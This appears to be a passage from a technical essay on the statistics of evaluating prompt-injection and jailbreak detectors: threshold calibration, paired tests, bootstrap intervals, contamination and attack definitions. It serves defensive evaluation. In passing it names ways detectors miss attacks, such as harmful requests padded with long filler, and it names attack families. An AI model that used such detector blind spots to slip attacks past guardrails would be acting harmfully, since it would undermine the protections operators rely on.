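If there are no ties, the distribution of this error doesn't depend on how the scores are distributed. When the threshold is the k-th highest of n calibration scores, the true FPR follows a Beta(k, n + 1 − k) distribution. This follows from replacing each score with the share of all benign inputs that score higher. These shares are uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, and the threshold's share, which is the true FPR, is the k-th smallest of the n calibration shares. *Reliable Statistical Guarantees for Conformal Predictors with Small Datasets* (Sánchez-Domínguez, Lacasa and colleagues, 2025) derives the same result for error margins around engineering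 predictions.

With 200 calibration prompts and a 5% false-positive budget, ten prompts may score above the threshold, so the threshold is the eleventh-highest score. The true FPR follows a Beta(11, 190) distribution. Its average is 5.5%, and it lies between 3.1% and 8.3% in nine calibration sets out of ten and above 8.3% in one out of twenty.

The bound of about 9% that Tehabsim and colleagues used for their Dolly thresholds is a little higher, as it should be, because they measured the realised rate on only 500 prompts. The combined distribution is a Beta-binomial, described in *Conformal prediction for full and sparse polynomial chaos expansions* (2026), and its one-in-twenty limit for these sample sizes is about 8.9%.

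For an estimated FPR near the budget α, the standard deviation of the true rate is about

√(α(1 − α) / (n + 2))

a formula that follows from the variance given in *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024). With 1,000 calibration prompts and a 1% budget, it is about 0.3 points. Two detectors calibrated to 1% on those prompts could easily have true FPRs of 0.8% and 1.3%.

*A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (2021) suggests that 1,000 calibration points are enough for most purposes. But its example uses a target error rate of 10%, and with 1,000 points the actual rate typically falls between 8% and 12%. Getting the same relative precision at a 1% false-positive rate takes about 11,000 prompts.

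An operator who must not exceed the budget can choose a stricter threshold. To be 95% confident that the true FPR is at most 1%, an evaluator with 1,000 calibration prompts has to set the threshold at the fifth-highest score instead of the eleventh. The average FPR is then 0.5%, so the detector misses more attacks. With fewer than 299 calibration prompts, even a threshold at the highest score doesn't give that confidence. For a budget of 0.1%, the minimum is 2,995 prompts.

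### How an error in FPR grows into an error in TPR

The error in TPR from a misplaced threshold depends on the slope of the ROC curve. If TPR rises 5 points for each point of FPR, an error of 0.3 points in FPR shifts TPR by 1.5 points. The slope can be far greater at the low FPRs where most comparisons take place. MTK's results on SAA attacks, described earlier, are an extreme case, but ordinary curves are also steep at low FPRs.

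PromptShield's 8-billion-parameter detector catches 65.3% of attacks at an FPR of 0.1%, but 47.5% at 0.05%. Suppose an evaluator calibrates it to 0.1% on 10,000 benign prompts. Only ten of them score above the threshold, so the true FPR could plausibly be anywhere from 0.06% to 0.17%. At 0.06%, the same detector's TPR would be more than ten points lower than at 0.1%.

The two sources of error combine roughly as

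(standard error of TPR)² = TPR(1 − TPR) / attacks + slope² × FPR(1 − FPR) / benign prompts

where the number of benign prompts is the size of the calibration set. On a steep curve the last term dominates, and collecting more attacks hardly helps. The slope itself is hard to estimate from a few high-scoring prompts. *Design-based causal inference for ROC curves* (2026) builds an interval for a point on the ROC curve from an estimate of the local slope, but guarantees that the estimate converges only at a fixed FPR, not at one that shrinks towards zero as the sample grows.

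### Comparing two detectors on the same prompts

Suppose detector A catches 140 of 200 attacks and detector B catches 130, with both thresholds set for an FPR of 1%. Their TPRs are 70% and 65%. Whether chance could explain this five-point difference depends on how often the detectors disagree on individual attacks, which the two TPRs don't show.

McNemar's test uses only the attacks that exactly one detector catches. If detectors A and B were equally good at these thresholds, either would be equally likely to be the one that catches each such attack. Suppose A alone catches 25 attacks and B alone catches 15. Forty fair coin tosses would split at least this unevenly about 15% of the time, so the p-value is 0.15 and A's lead is not distinguishable from chance.

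If the detectors agree more often, the same lead is stronger evidence. With b attacks caught only by A and c only by B, an approximate 95% interval for the difference between the TPRs on N attacks is

(b − c)/N ± 1.96 × √(b + c − (b − c)²/N) / N

| | Detectors disagree on 40 attacks | Detectors disagree on 14 attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Caught only by A | 25 | 12 |
| Caught only by B | 15 | 2 |
| A's lead in TPR | 5 points | 5 points |
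| McNemar's test, p-value | 0.15 | 0.01 |
| 95% interval, thresholds fixed | −1.2 to 11.2 points | 1.4 to 8.6 points |
| 95% interval, with threshold error | −2.7 to 12.7 points | −0.8 to 10.8 points |

A test that treated the two sets of results as coming from different prompts would give a p-value of about 0.29 in both columns. *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP* (2026), which compares instructions for classifying scanned documents, rejects such tests as invalid and less powerful for this design. With 1,001 documents, its paired comparisons could detect differences of about 1.2 to 2.4 points. To have an 80% chance of confirming a true five-point lead between the detectors in the example, an evaluator would need about 630 attacks at the rate of disagreement in the left column and about 220 at the rate in the right column.

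McNemar's test also works on benign prompts. *Compbdt*, a paper on a program for comparing medical tests, discusses it for both sick and healthy people, who correspond to attacks and benign prompts. In the earlier calibration example, detectors A and B flagged 23 and 18 of 2,000 benign test prompts. Even if A had flagged all 18 of B's false alarms plus five more, the p-value would be 0.06. The true rates may still differ, but 2,000 prompts are too few to tell them apart.

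The test treats the thresholds as fixed, so it doesn't show whether A would still lead at an FPR of 1% if another calibration set had produced different thresholds. The last row of the table includes this uncertainty, assuming 1,000 calibration prompts, a slope of 5 on both ROC curves and independent errors in the two thresholds. The interval in the right-hand column now includes zero. Significant evidence that A beats B at two particular thresholds may therefore be too weak to show that A is better at that FPR.

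In practice, the evaluator can get this interval from a paired bootstrap without estimating any slopes:

1. Draw as many benign calibration prompts as there are in the calibration set, at random and with replacement, so that some appear twice and others not at all. Draw the attacks in the same way. Use the same draws for both detectors.
2. Set both thresholds again from the redrawn benign prompts.
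3. Compute both TPRs on the redrawn attacks and store the difference.
4. Repeat this several thousand times. The range from the 2.5th to the 97.5th percentile of the differences is the 95% interval.

If the prompts come in groups of near-duplicates, the evaluator draws whole groups.

In *pROC*, Robin, Turck and colleagues (2011) present software that compares two classifiers' TPRs at a chosen FPR in nearly this way, rebuilding both ROC curves in every resample. It uses 2,000 resamples by default, and in their experience 10,000 give a fair estimate of an interval's second significant digit. They also warn against computing an interval at a particular threshold and reporting only its TPR side, because the FPR at that threshold is uncertain too.

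*Confidently Wrong* resamples only the attacks, 1,000 times, so it doesn't account for the uncertainty of its thresholds. About four of deepset's 399 benign prompts score above each threshold, so the true FPR on similar prompts could plausibly be anywhere from 0.5% to 2.3%. The paper reports the severity of missed attacks only where a detector missed at least ten. The same minimum would be sensible for false alarms, because a bootstrap can only redraw the high scores already in the sample. Its results are erratic with three false alarms, and with none it always returns an FPR of zero.

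### Gate's intervals and the competitor's missing one

Goehausen and Sousa give every headline figure for Gate a bootstrap interval from 10,000 resamples. The bootstrap is stratified, so each resample keeps the original number of attacks and of benign prompts from each dataset, and no small dataset drops out. They also flag datasets with fewer than 200 prompts.

When a competitor was scored on fewer prompts than Gate, Gate's interval comes from subsamples of its results that match the competitor's prompt count. The ILION-Bench interval given earlier, from 83.7% to 85.5%, comes from subsamples of 380 of Gate's 400 prompts and is surprisingly narrow. If about half the prompts are attacks, an ordinary bootstrap of 400 prompts would give an interval nearly 8 points wide, from roughly 81% to 88%. The published width is almost exactly what drawing the 380 prompts without replacement would produce.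 If the subsamples were drawn that way, the interval measures only how much the score changes when 20 prompts are left out, not how much it would change on a new sample.

The difference between the two intervals matters for the comparison with Lakera Guard, whose F1 of 80.9% is well outside the published interval but close to the lower end of the wider one. When thresholds are matched at Lakera Guard's FPR, Gate leads by 3.0 points, and 400 prompts are too few to distinguish that lead from chance unless the two detectors make mostly the same mistakes.

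The rule that a competitor's score inside Gate's interval is "within noise" also ignores the sampling error in that score. If two equally good detectors have scores with the same standard error, measured on independent samples, the competitor's score should fall outside Gate's 95% interval about 17% of the time, not 5%. A fair test would require a lead about 1.4 times as large. On shared prompts the scores tend to rise and fall together, which makes the rule less lenient, but a paired test requires the competitor's verdict on each prompt. Publishing these verdicts along with the totals makes later comparisons much more precise.

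Some of Gate's leads are larger than sampling error in the attack prompts is likely to explain. On deepset's 263 attacks, Gate's TPR is about 81% and Lakera Guard's is 70.7%. Even an unpaired interval for the difference, which counts the sampling error in both TPRs, runs from about 3 to 18 points. But this interval doesn't include the uncertainty in the FPRs. The two detectors are matched at three false alarms in 399 benign prompts, so their true FPRs could each be anywhere from about 0.2% to 2.2%.

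### A dozen datasets, a dozen chances

If an evaluator compares two equally good detectors on twelve independent datasets, testing each at the usual 5% level, the chance of at least one spurious difference is 1 − 0.95¹², or 46%. Leaderboards create more chances because they compare more detectors. Fifteen detectors make 105 pairs on every dataset, and each additional FPR budget adds another 105 comparisons per dataset.

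The Bonferroni correction, which *BELLS-O* uses, divides the 5% significance threshold by the number of tests. With twelve tests, a difference is significant only if its p-value is below 0.0042. Holm's method, which *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP* uses, gives the same protection and finds more real differences. The evaluator sorts the p-values and compares the smallest with 0.05/12, the next with 0.05/11 and so on, stopping at the first failure. If the three smallest are 0.003, 0.004 and 0.02, the first two pass and the third fails because it exceeds 0.05/10. Evaluators have to apply such corrections themselves, because tools such as the software by Robin and colleagues test each pair separately.

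Counting how often a detector ranks first has the same problem. Goehausen and Sousa report that Gate ranks first on 8 of 15 datasets. One of these is the prompt-leaking part of GenTel-Bench, where Gate's F1 is 99.7% and that of LangKit's scanner is 99.3%. If half the prompts are attacks, these scores correspond to about three and seven errors per 1,000 prompts, a difference that could well be due to chance. The count gives this result the same weight as Gate's 10.8-point lead on another dataset.

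An evaluator can avoid most of these corrections by naming one main result in advance, such as the average TPR over all datasets at an FPR of 1%, and computing a single paired interval for it. The other results are then descriptive. The interval applies to new prompts from the same twelve datasets, but not to other datasets. For a claim about datasets in general, each dataset is only one observation. If detector A beats detector B on nine of the twelve, a two-sided sign test gives a p-value of 0.15. A would have to win on at least ten to bring it below 0.05, regardless of how many prompts each dataset contains.

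## Differences that equal false-positive rates do not remove

Two detectors with the same FPR on the same benign prompts can still score differently for reasons that have little to do with how well they would protect an application, and moving a threshold does not correct for these reasons. One detector may have been trained on prompts from the test datasets. Their publishers may define attacks differently, the test may contain mostly attacks that suit one of the detectors, or the evaluator may have given them different text.

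### Training on other prompts from the test sources

Fomin evaluated the activation probe in two ways. Five-fold cross-validation shuffles the prompts, trains on four-fifths of them and tests on the remaining fifth, so the training data include other prompts from every test dataset. Leave-one-dataset-out withholds the whole test dataset from training. The table gives the AUROC of probes that read the activations of four language models.

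| Language model | Cross-validation | Leave-one-dataset-out |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.996 | 0.912 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 0.999 | 0.920 |
| Qwen-3.5-4B | 0.998 | 0.845 |
| Qwen-3.5-2B | 0.998 | 0.829 |

If the scores followed bell curves of equal width, an AUROC of 0.996 would mean a TPR of about 92% at an FPR of 1%, and an AUROC of 0.912 would mean about 34%. The choice of evaluation method can also reverse a ranking. Under cross-validation, the probe on the smaller Qwen model is slightly ahead of the one on Llama, but it is 8 points behind when the test dataset is new to both.

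Part of the gap may come from pooling, because the right-hand column combines scores from 17 separately trained probes whose scales can differ. But the gap also appears within single datasets. On jayavibhav, accuracy was 94.5% for a probe trained on other jayavibhav prompts and 69.1% for one trained without any. The figures were 95.8% and 77.8% on Qualifire, and the gap was much smaller on SafeGuard, at 97.9% and 96.7%. The two tests used somewhat different samples of each dataset. On jayavibhav, the best possible threshold would have raised the second probe's F1 by less than a point, so a badly placed threshold doesn't explain the result there.

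Each dataset has its own patterns, such as a fixed email layout, a few recurring attack phrasings, or a particular way of labelling borderline cases. A detector trained on part of a dataset gives higher scores to the remaining attacks and lower scores to the remaining benign prompts. This raises the whole ROC curve on that dataset, so the detector has an advantage at any FPR the evaluator chooses.

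Gate has an advantage over most of its competitors because it was trained on prompts from the same datasets used to test it. Goehausen and Sousa trained and tested it by five-fold cross-validation on 16 benchmarks, then compared its results with published figures for other detectors. When Gate scored a prompt from the deepset dataset, it had usually been trained on about four-fifths of the other prompts in that dataset. An off-the-shelf detector may not have been trained on any of them. In a separate check, Goehausen and Sousa kept near-duplicates on the same side of the split, but this doesn't remove the advantage because the training data still includes other prompts from the same source.

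The Gate paper marks vendors' own scores as upper bounds because a vendor's training data may overlap with the test dataset. By that standard, Gate's headline figures are upper bounds too. The paper also reports a leave-one-dataset-out test, in which the score on ILION-Bench was far below the average, but its matched comparisons don't use the predictions from that test. Using them would have been fairer to detectors that had never seen the datasets.

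Withholding a single dataset from training may not test a detector on an unfamiliar kind of attack if a similar dataset stays in. When Fomin withheld AdvBench and HarmBench together, the probe's accuracy on them fell from 71.1% to 44.6%. Both datasets consist of harmful requests, so withholding both removed almost every example of that kind of attack from the training data. The 44.6% therefore measures accuracy on an unfamiliar kind of attack, and the 71.1% measures accuracy on a new source of a familiar kind. Withholding all the jailbreak datasets together, or all the indirect-injection datasets, lowered accuracy by only about a point.

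Leave-one-dataset-out evaluation can put the evaluator's own detector at a disadvantage. The probe in Fomin's comparison was never trained on the dataset it was tested on, but Prompt Guard 2 may have been trained on some of the same public datasets.

### Looking for contamination

An evaluator can withhold datasets only from detectors they train themselves. For a detector that is already trained, they can search its training data for the test prompts. In *HiveTraceGuard-Pro*, Oblakov, Sadiekh and Kokuykin (2026) did this for their own detector, a small language model that screens Russian and English text. They searched 736,803 texts from the training data for word sequences shared with each test prompt. To check the method, they planted test prompts among the training texts, and the search found them all, even with a fifth of each prompt cut off.

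At least 27.1% of the prompts in the Russian injection test overlapped with the detector's training data. So did 21.3% of the prompts in Aegis-2.0, a safety dataset, and 10.0% of the attacks in S-Eval, a collection of harmful and adversarial prompts. All the overlap in S-Eval came from one family of jailbreaks, whose templates appeared word for word in the training data. Excluding that family lowered the detector's true-positive rate on S-Eval from 80.6% to 78.4%.

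This drop doesn't measure the benefit of having seen the templates, because the detector caught 99.6% of the family, and removing any group with such a high TPR would lower the average by about the same amount. The family may be easy for every detector. Results for detectors that had never trained on the templates would help settle this, but the paper reports no competitor's score on the reduced test set.

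Oblakov and colleagues could have computed those scores, since they ran the competitors themselves. But they couldn't remove the prompts that each competitor had trained on, because that requires the competitor's training data. They flagged one competitor, a detector from Nvidia, because its training data derive partly from Aegis-2.0, but a reader can't assume that the others weren't trained on any of the test prompts.

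A search for shared words can also miss overlap. The English and Russian versions of the injection test are translations of the same prompts, yet the search found only 0.07% overlap for the English version. Removing the matches may not change the result either. The detector missed 4 of the 4,417 Russian injections, so its TPR stays near 99.9% whichever prompts are removed, and the remaining prompts still come from a source it trained on.

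Goehausen and Sousa point out that almost every detector built on a language model was probably exposed to some public test prompts during pretraining, which they call a property of the field rather than of any one system. However, a detector learns how a dataset's annotators decided only by training on the prompts together with the label "attack", not by processing the same text from a web page.

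An evaluator who can't see a detector's training data can check for contamination by testing it on new prompts. *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (2025) tested ten safety detectors and reports a 57.2% drop in performance on prompts that didn't come from public benchmarks. The paper treats the drop as a possible sign of contamination, but the new prompts may just have been harder. An evaluator can distinguish the two explanations by comparing each detector's drop. If all of them lose about 20 points, difficulty is the likelier cause. If one loses 50 and the rest lose 10, that detector may have been trained on the public prompts, or it may not target the new kind of attack.

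### What counts as an attack

Llama Guard targets harmful content and Prompt Guard 2 targets injections and jailbreaks, so only Llama Guard should flag a plain harmful request, such as a question about how to get firearms illegally.

The label for this class can determine which detector scores higher. The table uses a hypothetical test set of 1,000 jailbreaks, 1,000 plain harmful requests and 8,000 harmless prompts. It applies the detection rates that Fomin measured for Llama Guard and the probe when both flagged 3.0% of harmless prompts.

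| Plain harmful requests count as | Llama Guard: TPR | Llama Guard: FPR | Probe: TPR | Probe: FPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks | 63.2% | 3.0% | 59.8% | 3.0% |
| Neither (left out) | 28.9% | 3.0% | 55.6% | 3.0% |
| Benign | 28.9% | 13.5% | 55.6% | 9.8% |

Each detector flags the same prompts in every row. Llama Guard leads by 3 points if the harmful requests count as attacks, but the probe leads by 27 points if they are left out. If they count as benign, the FPRs are no longer equal. To bring Llama Guard's FPR back to 3.0%, the evaluator would have to raise the threshold until Llama Guard let through at least 700 of the harmful requests Meta designed it to catch.

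A detector can fail on a new test set because it was built to detect something else, and this can look like contamination. *GuardNet* reports that Protect AI's detector had an F1 of 1.000 on a test set that overlapped with public data and 0.000 on JBB-Behaviors, a set of 200 newer prompts, and presents this as evidence of memorisation. But JBB-Behaviors consists of plain requests, half of them harmful, and a detector built to detect injected instructions would fail on it even if it had memorised nothing. In Fomin's tests, Protect AI's detector caught 73.6% of jailbreaks and none of the plain harmful requests. The F1 of zero also applies to only one threshold, since a threshold low enough to flag all 200 prompts would give 0.67. A set of new injections would test the memorisation claim better.

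Rai had the same problem with PoisonedRAG, a set of retrieved documents that contain false facts. Rai's detector caught 0.7% of them, compared with 14.3% for the same language model before training. Rai concludes that the documents fall outside the detector's task because they contain no instructions. An operator who wants to detect false facts needs another kind of detector, whatever the FPR.

The evaluator can find such disagreements by looking for a class of prompts on which a detector's rate is close to 0% or 100% while its other rates are ordinary, then reading a few dozen of the detector's misses and false alarms. If the disputed prompts form a recognisable class, the evaluator can match the FPRs on prompts that everyone would call benign and report the share of the disputed class that each detector flags. Operators can then decide whether they want those prompts blocked.

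### Which attacks are in the average

Even when everyone agrees on the labels, an average TPR depends on how many attacks of each kind the test contains:

pooled TPR = (n₁ × TPR₁ + n₂ × TPR₂ + …) / (n₁ + n₂ + …)

Each n is the number of attacks in one family. In the example above, jailbreaks and plain harmful requests were equally common. At the same rates, Llama Guard leads if plain harmful requests make up more than about 44% of the attacks, and the probe leads below that share.

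Attack families with the same name can produce very different detection rates, depending on the datasets in them. Fomin's probe caught 90.8% of the harmful requests in AdvBench and 42.8% of those in HarmBench. The pooled TPR is about 70% with 520 prompts from AdvBench and 400 from HarmBench, but it would be 83% with only 100 from HarmBench. The probe also caught 98.9% of the injections in InjecAgent, which hides them in tool outputs, and about 63% of those in BIPIA. A result for "harmful requests" or "indirect injection" therefore needs the names of the datasets beside it.

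A large attack family can also contain little variety. The SAA jailbreaks all make the same request, so Tehabsim and colleagues built a second version, SAA-850, with 850 different requests. They also tested those requests without the adversarial suffix. If a detector flags the bare requests as often as the full attacks, it is probably reacting to the subject rather than the jailbreak.

Weighting each dataset equally keeps the largest from dominating the average. Gate's TPR at its 1% FPR threshold is 95.4% when Goehausen and Sousa pool all the attacks and 92.7% when they average over the datasets, so Gate does worse on some of the smaller ones. But equal weights per dataset still give more weight to an attack family with many datasets. An evaluator with five jailbreak datasets and one indirect-injection dataset can average the five first, then give the two families equal weight.

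The choice of dataset groups affects a ranking however the groups are weighted. Oblakov and colleagues ranked 35 detectors on 19 groups of datasets, three of which came from their own team. Their detector came third overall and fifth without those three groups. They combined the groups with a geometric mean, which multiplies the scores, so one score near zero can sharply lower the total. A detector with 0.8 on 18 groups and 0.0001 on the last would get 0.50. Protect AI's detector got a total of 0.0003 and the larger Prompt Guard 2 got 0.0006. Most of the groups test for harmful content and only one is devoted to prompt injection, so a developer can learn almost nothing from these totals about how the two detectors handle injections.

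The most useful result is therefore the TPR for each attack family at the common FPR. Equal weights are a reasonable default for averaging these rates, provided the evaluator chooses the families before seeing the scores. An operator who expects mostly injected emails can give that family more weight.

### What text each detector receives

Each message in a conversation with a language model has a role, such as system, user, assistant or tool, and detectors differ in which roles they accept. Fomin's probe read whole conversations, including descriptions of the available tools. For Prompt Guard 2, Fomin joined the messages into plain text with the role in front of each. Llama Guard accepts only alternating user and assistant messages, so Fomin put the system prompt in the first user message.

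Neither Meta detector has a result on InjecAgent, because neither accepts tool descriptions. But Prompt Guard 2 reads plain text, so an evaluator could give it the tool's output alone. Fomin made a similar adjustment for the prompted judge by writing the tool information into the user's message. A missing result can therefore reflect the evaluator's choice of input format as well as the detector's limits.

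A detector can flag the text around an attack rather than the attack itself. Every password-extraction prompt in Fomin's collection comes with the same system prompt, which tells the model to guard a secret password. Prompt Guard 2 and the detectors from Protect AI and deepset all caught 100% of these attacks. The collection contains no harmless questions with that system prompt, so the detectors may have been flagging the system prompt. An evaluator could check by pairing the system prompt with harmless questions, or by scoring the user's message alone.

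In Rai's comparison, the new detector received the user's question and the retrieved document, while the other detectors received only the document. When Rai ran the new detector without the question, its TPR fell from 99.4% to 98.7% and its FPR rose from 2.6% to 3.8%, still far better than Protect AI's 88.8% and 7.0%. The extra input therefore explains little of the lead. Training may explain more of it, because the same language model generated the training and test examples. Rai found no near-duplicates between them, but the same attack templates appear in both.

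Truncation can remove the detector's own instructions as well as an attack. HiveTraceGuard-Pro's prompt starts with the safety policy and ends with the message to be judged and a line identifying that message. Software that truncates the prompt removes either the policy or the message, depending on which end it cuts. Length can cause misses even without truncation. In one trial by Oblakov and colleagues, the detector labelled a harmful request safe when about 80,000 tokens of filler accompanied it.

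Some detectors also return answers that the evaluator's software can't read. Oblakov and colleagues left these cases out of each detector's results, which in the worst case removed 421 of 1,709 prompts, or 24.6%. Leaving them out can never give a lower score than counting them as errors, and the detectors' rates no longer come from the same prompts. Even readable answers can depend on the software. Oblakov and colleagues' own detector raised 475 false alarms on 3,599 benign prompts in one test program and 500 in another.

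To reduce these differences, the evaluator can give every detector the same untrusted text, without roles or a system prompt, and then retest each one in the format its publisher recommends, setting a new threshold for each format.

### Signs and controls

| Difference | Sign that reveals it | Control |
|---|---|---|
| One detector trained on the test sources | Its results fall sharply under leave-one-dataset-out | Withhold whole datasets, and withhold closely related ones together |
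| Undisclosed training data may contain test prompts | One detector falls much further than the others on new prompts of the same kind | Test all detectors on prompts written after their release |
| Publishers define attacks differently | A detector flags almost none or almost all of one class, with ordinary rates elsewhere | Match FPRs on undisputed benign prompts and report the disputed class separately |
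| The attack mix favours one detector | The ranking changes when the weights change | Report every family, and average with equal weights over families chosen in advance |
| One detector reads only part of the input | Its misses cluster among long inputs, or among attacks near the end | Split long inputs so that each detector reads all of the text |
| Roles, system prompts or tool messages differ | The rates change when the same text has a different wrapper | Use the same text for all, include benign prompts in the same wrapper, and set a new threshold for each format |
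| Some verdicts are unusable | The number of scored prompts differs between detectors | Fix one rule for unreadable answers in advance and report how many there were |
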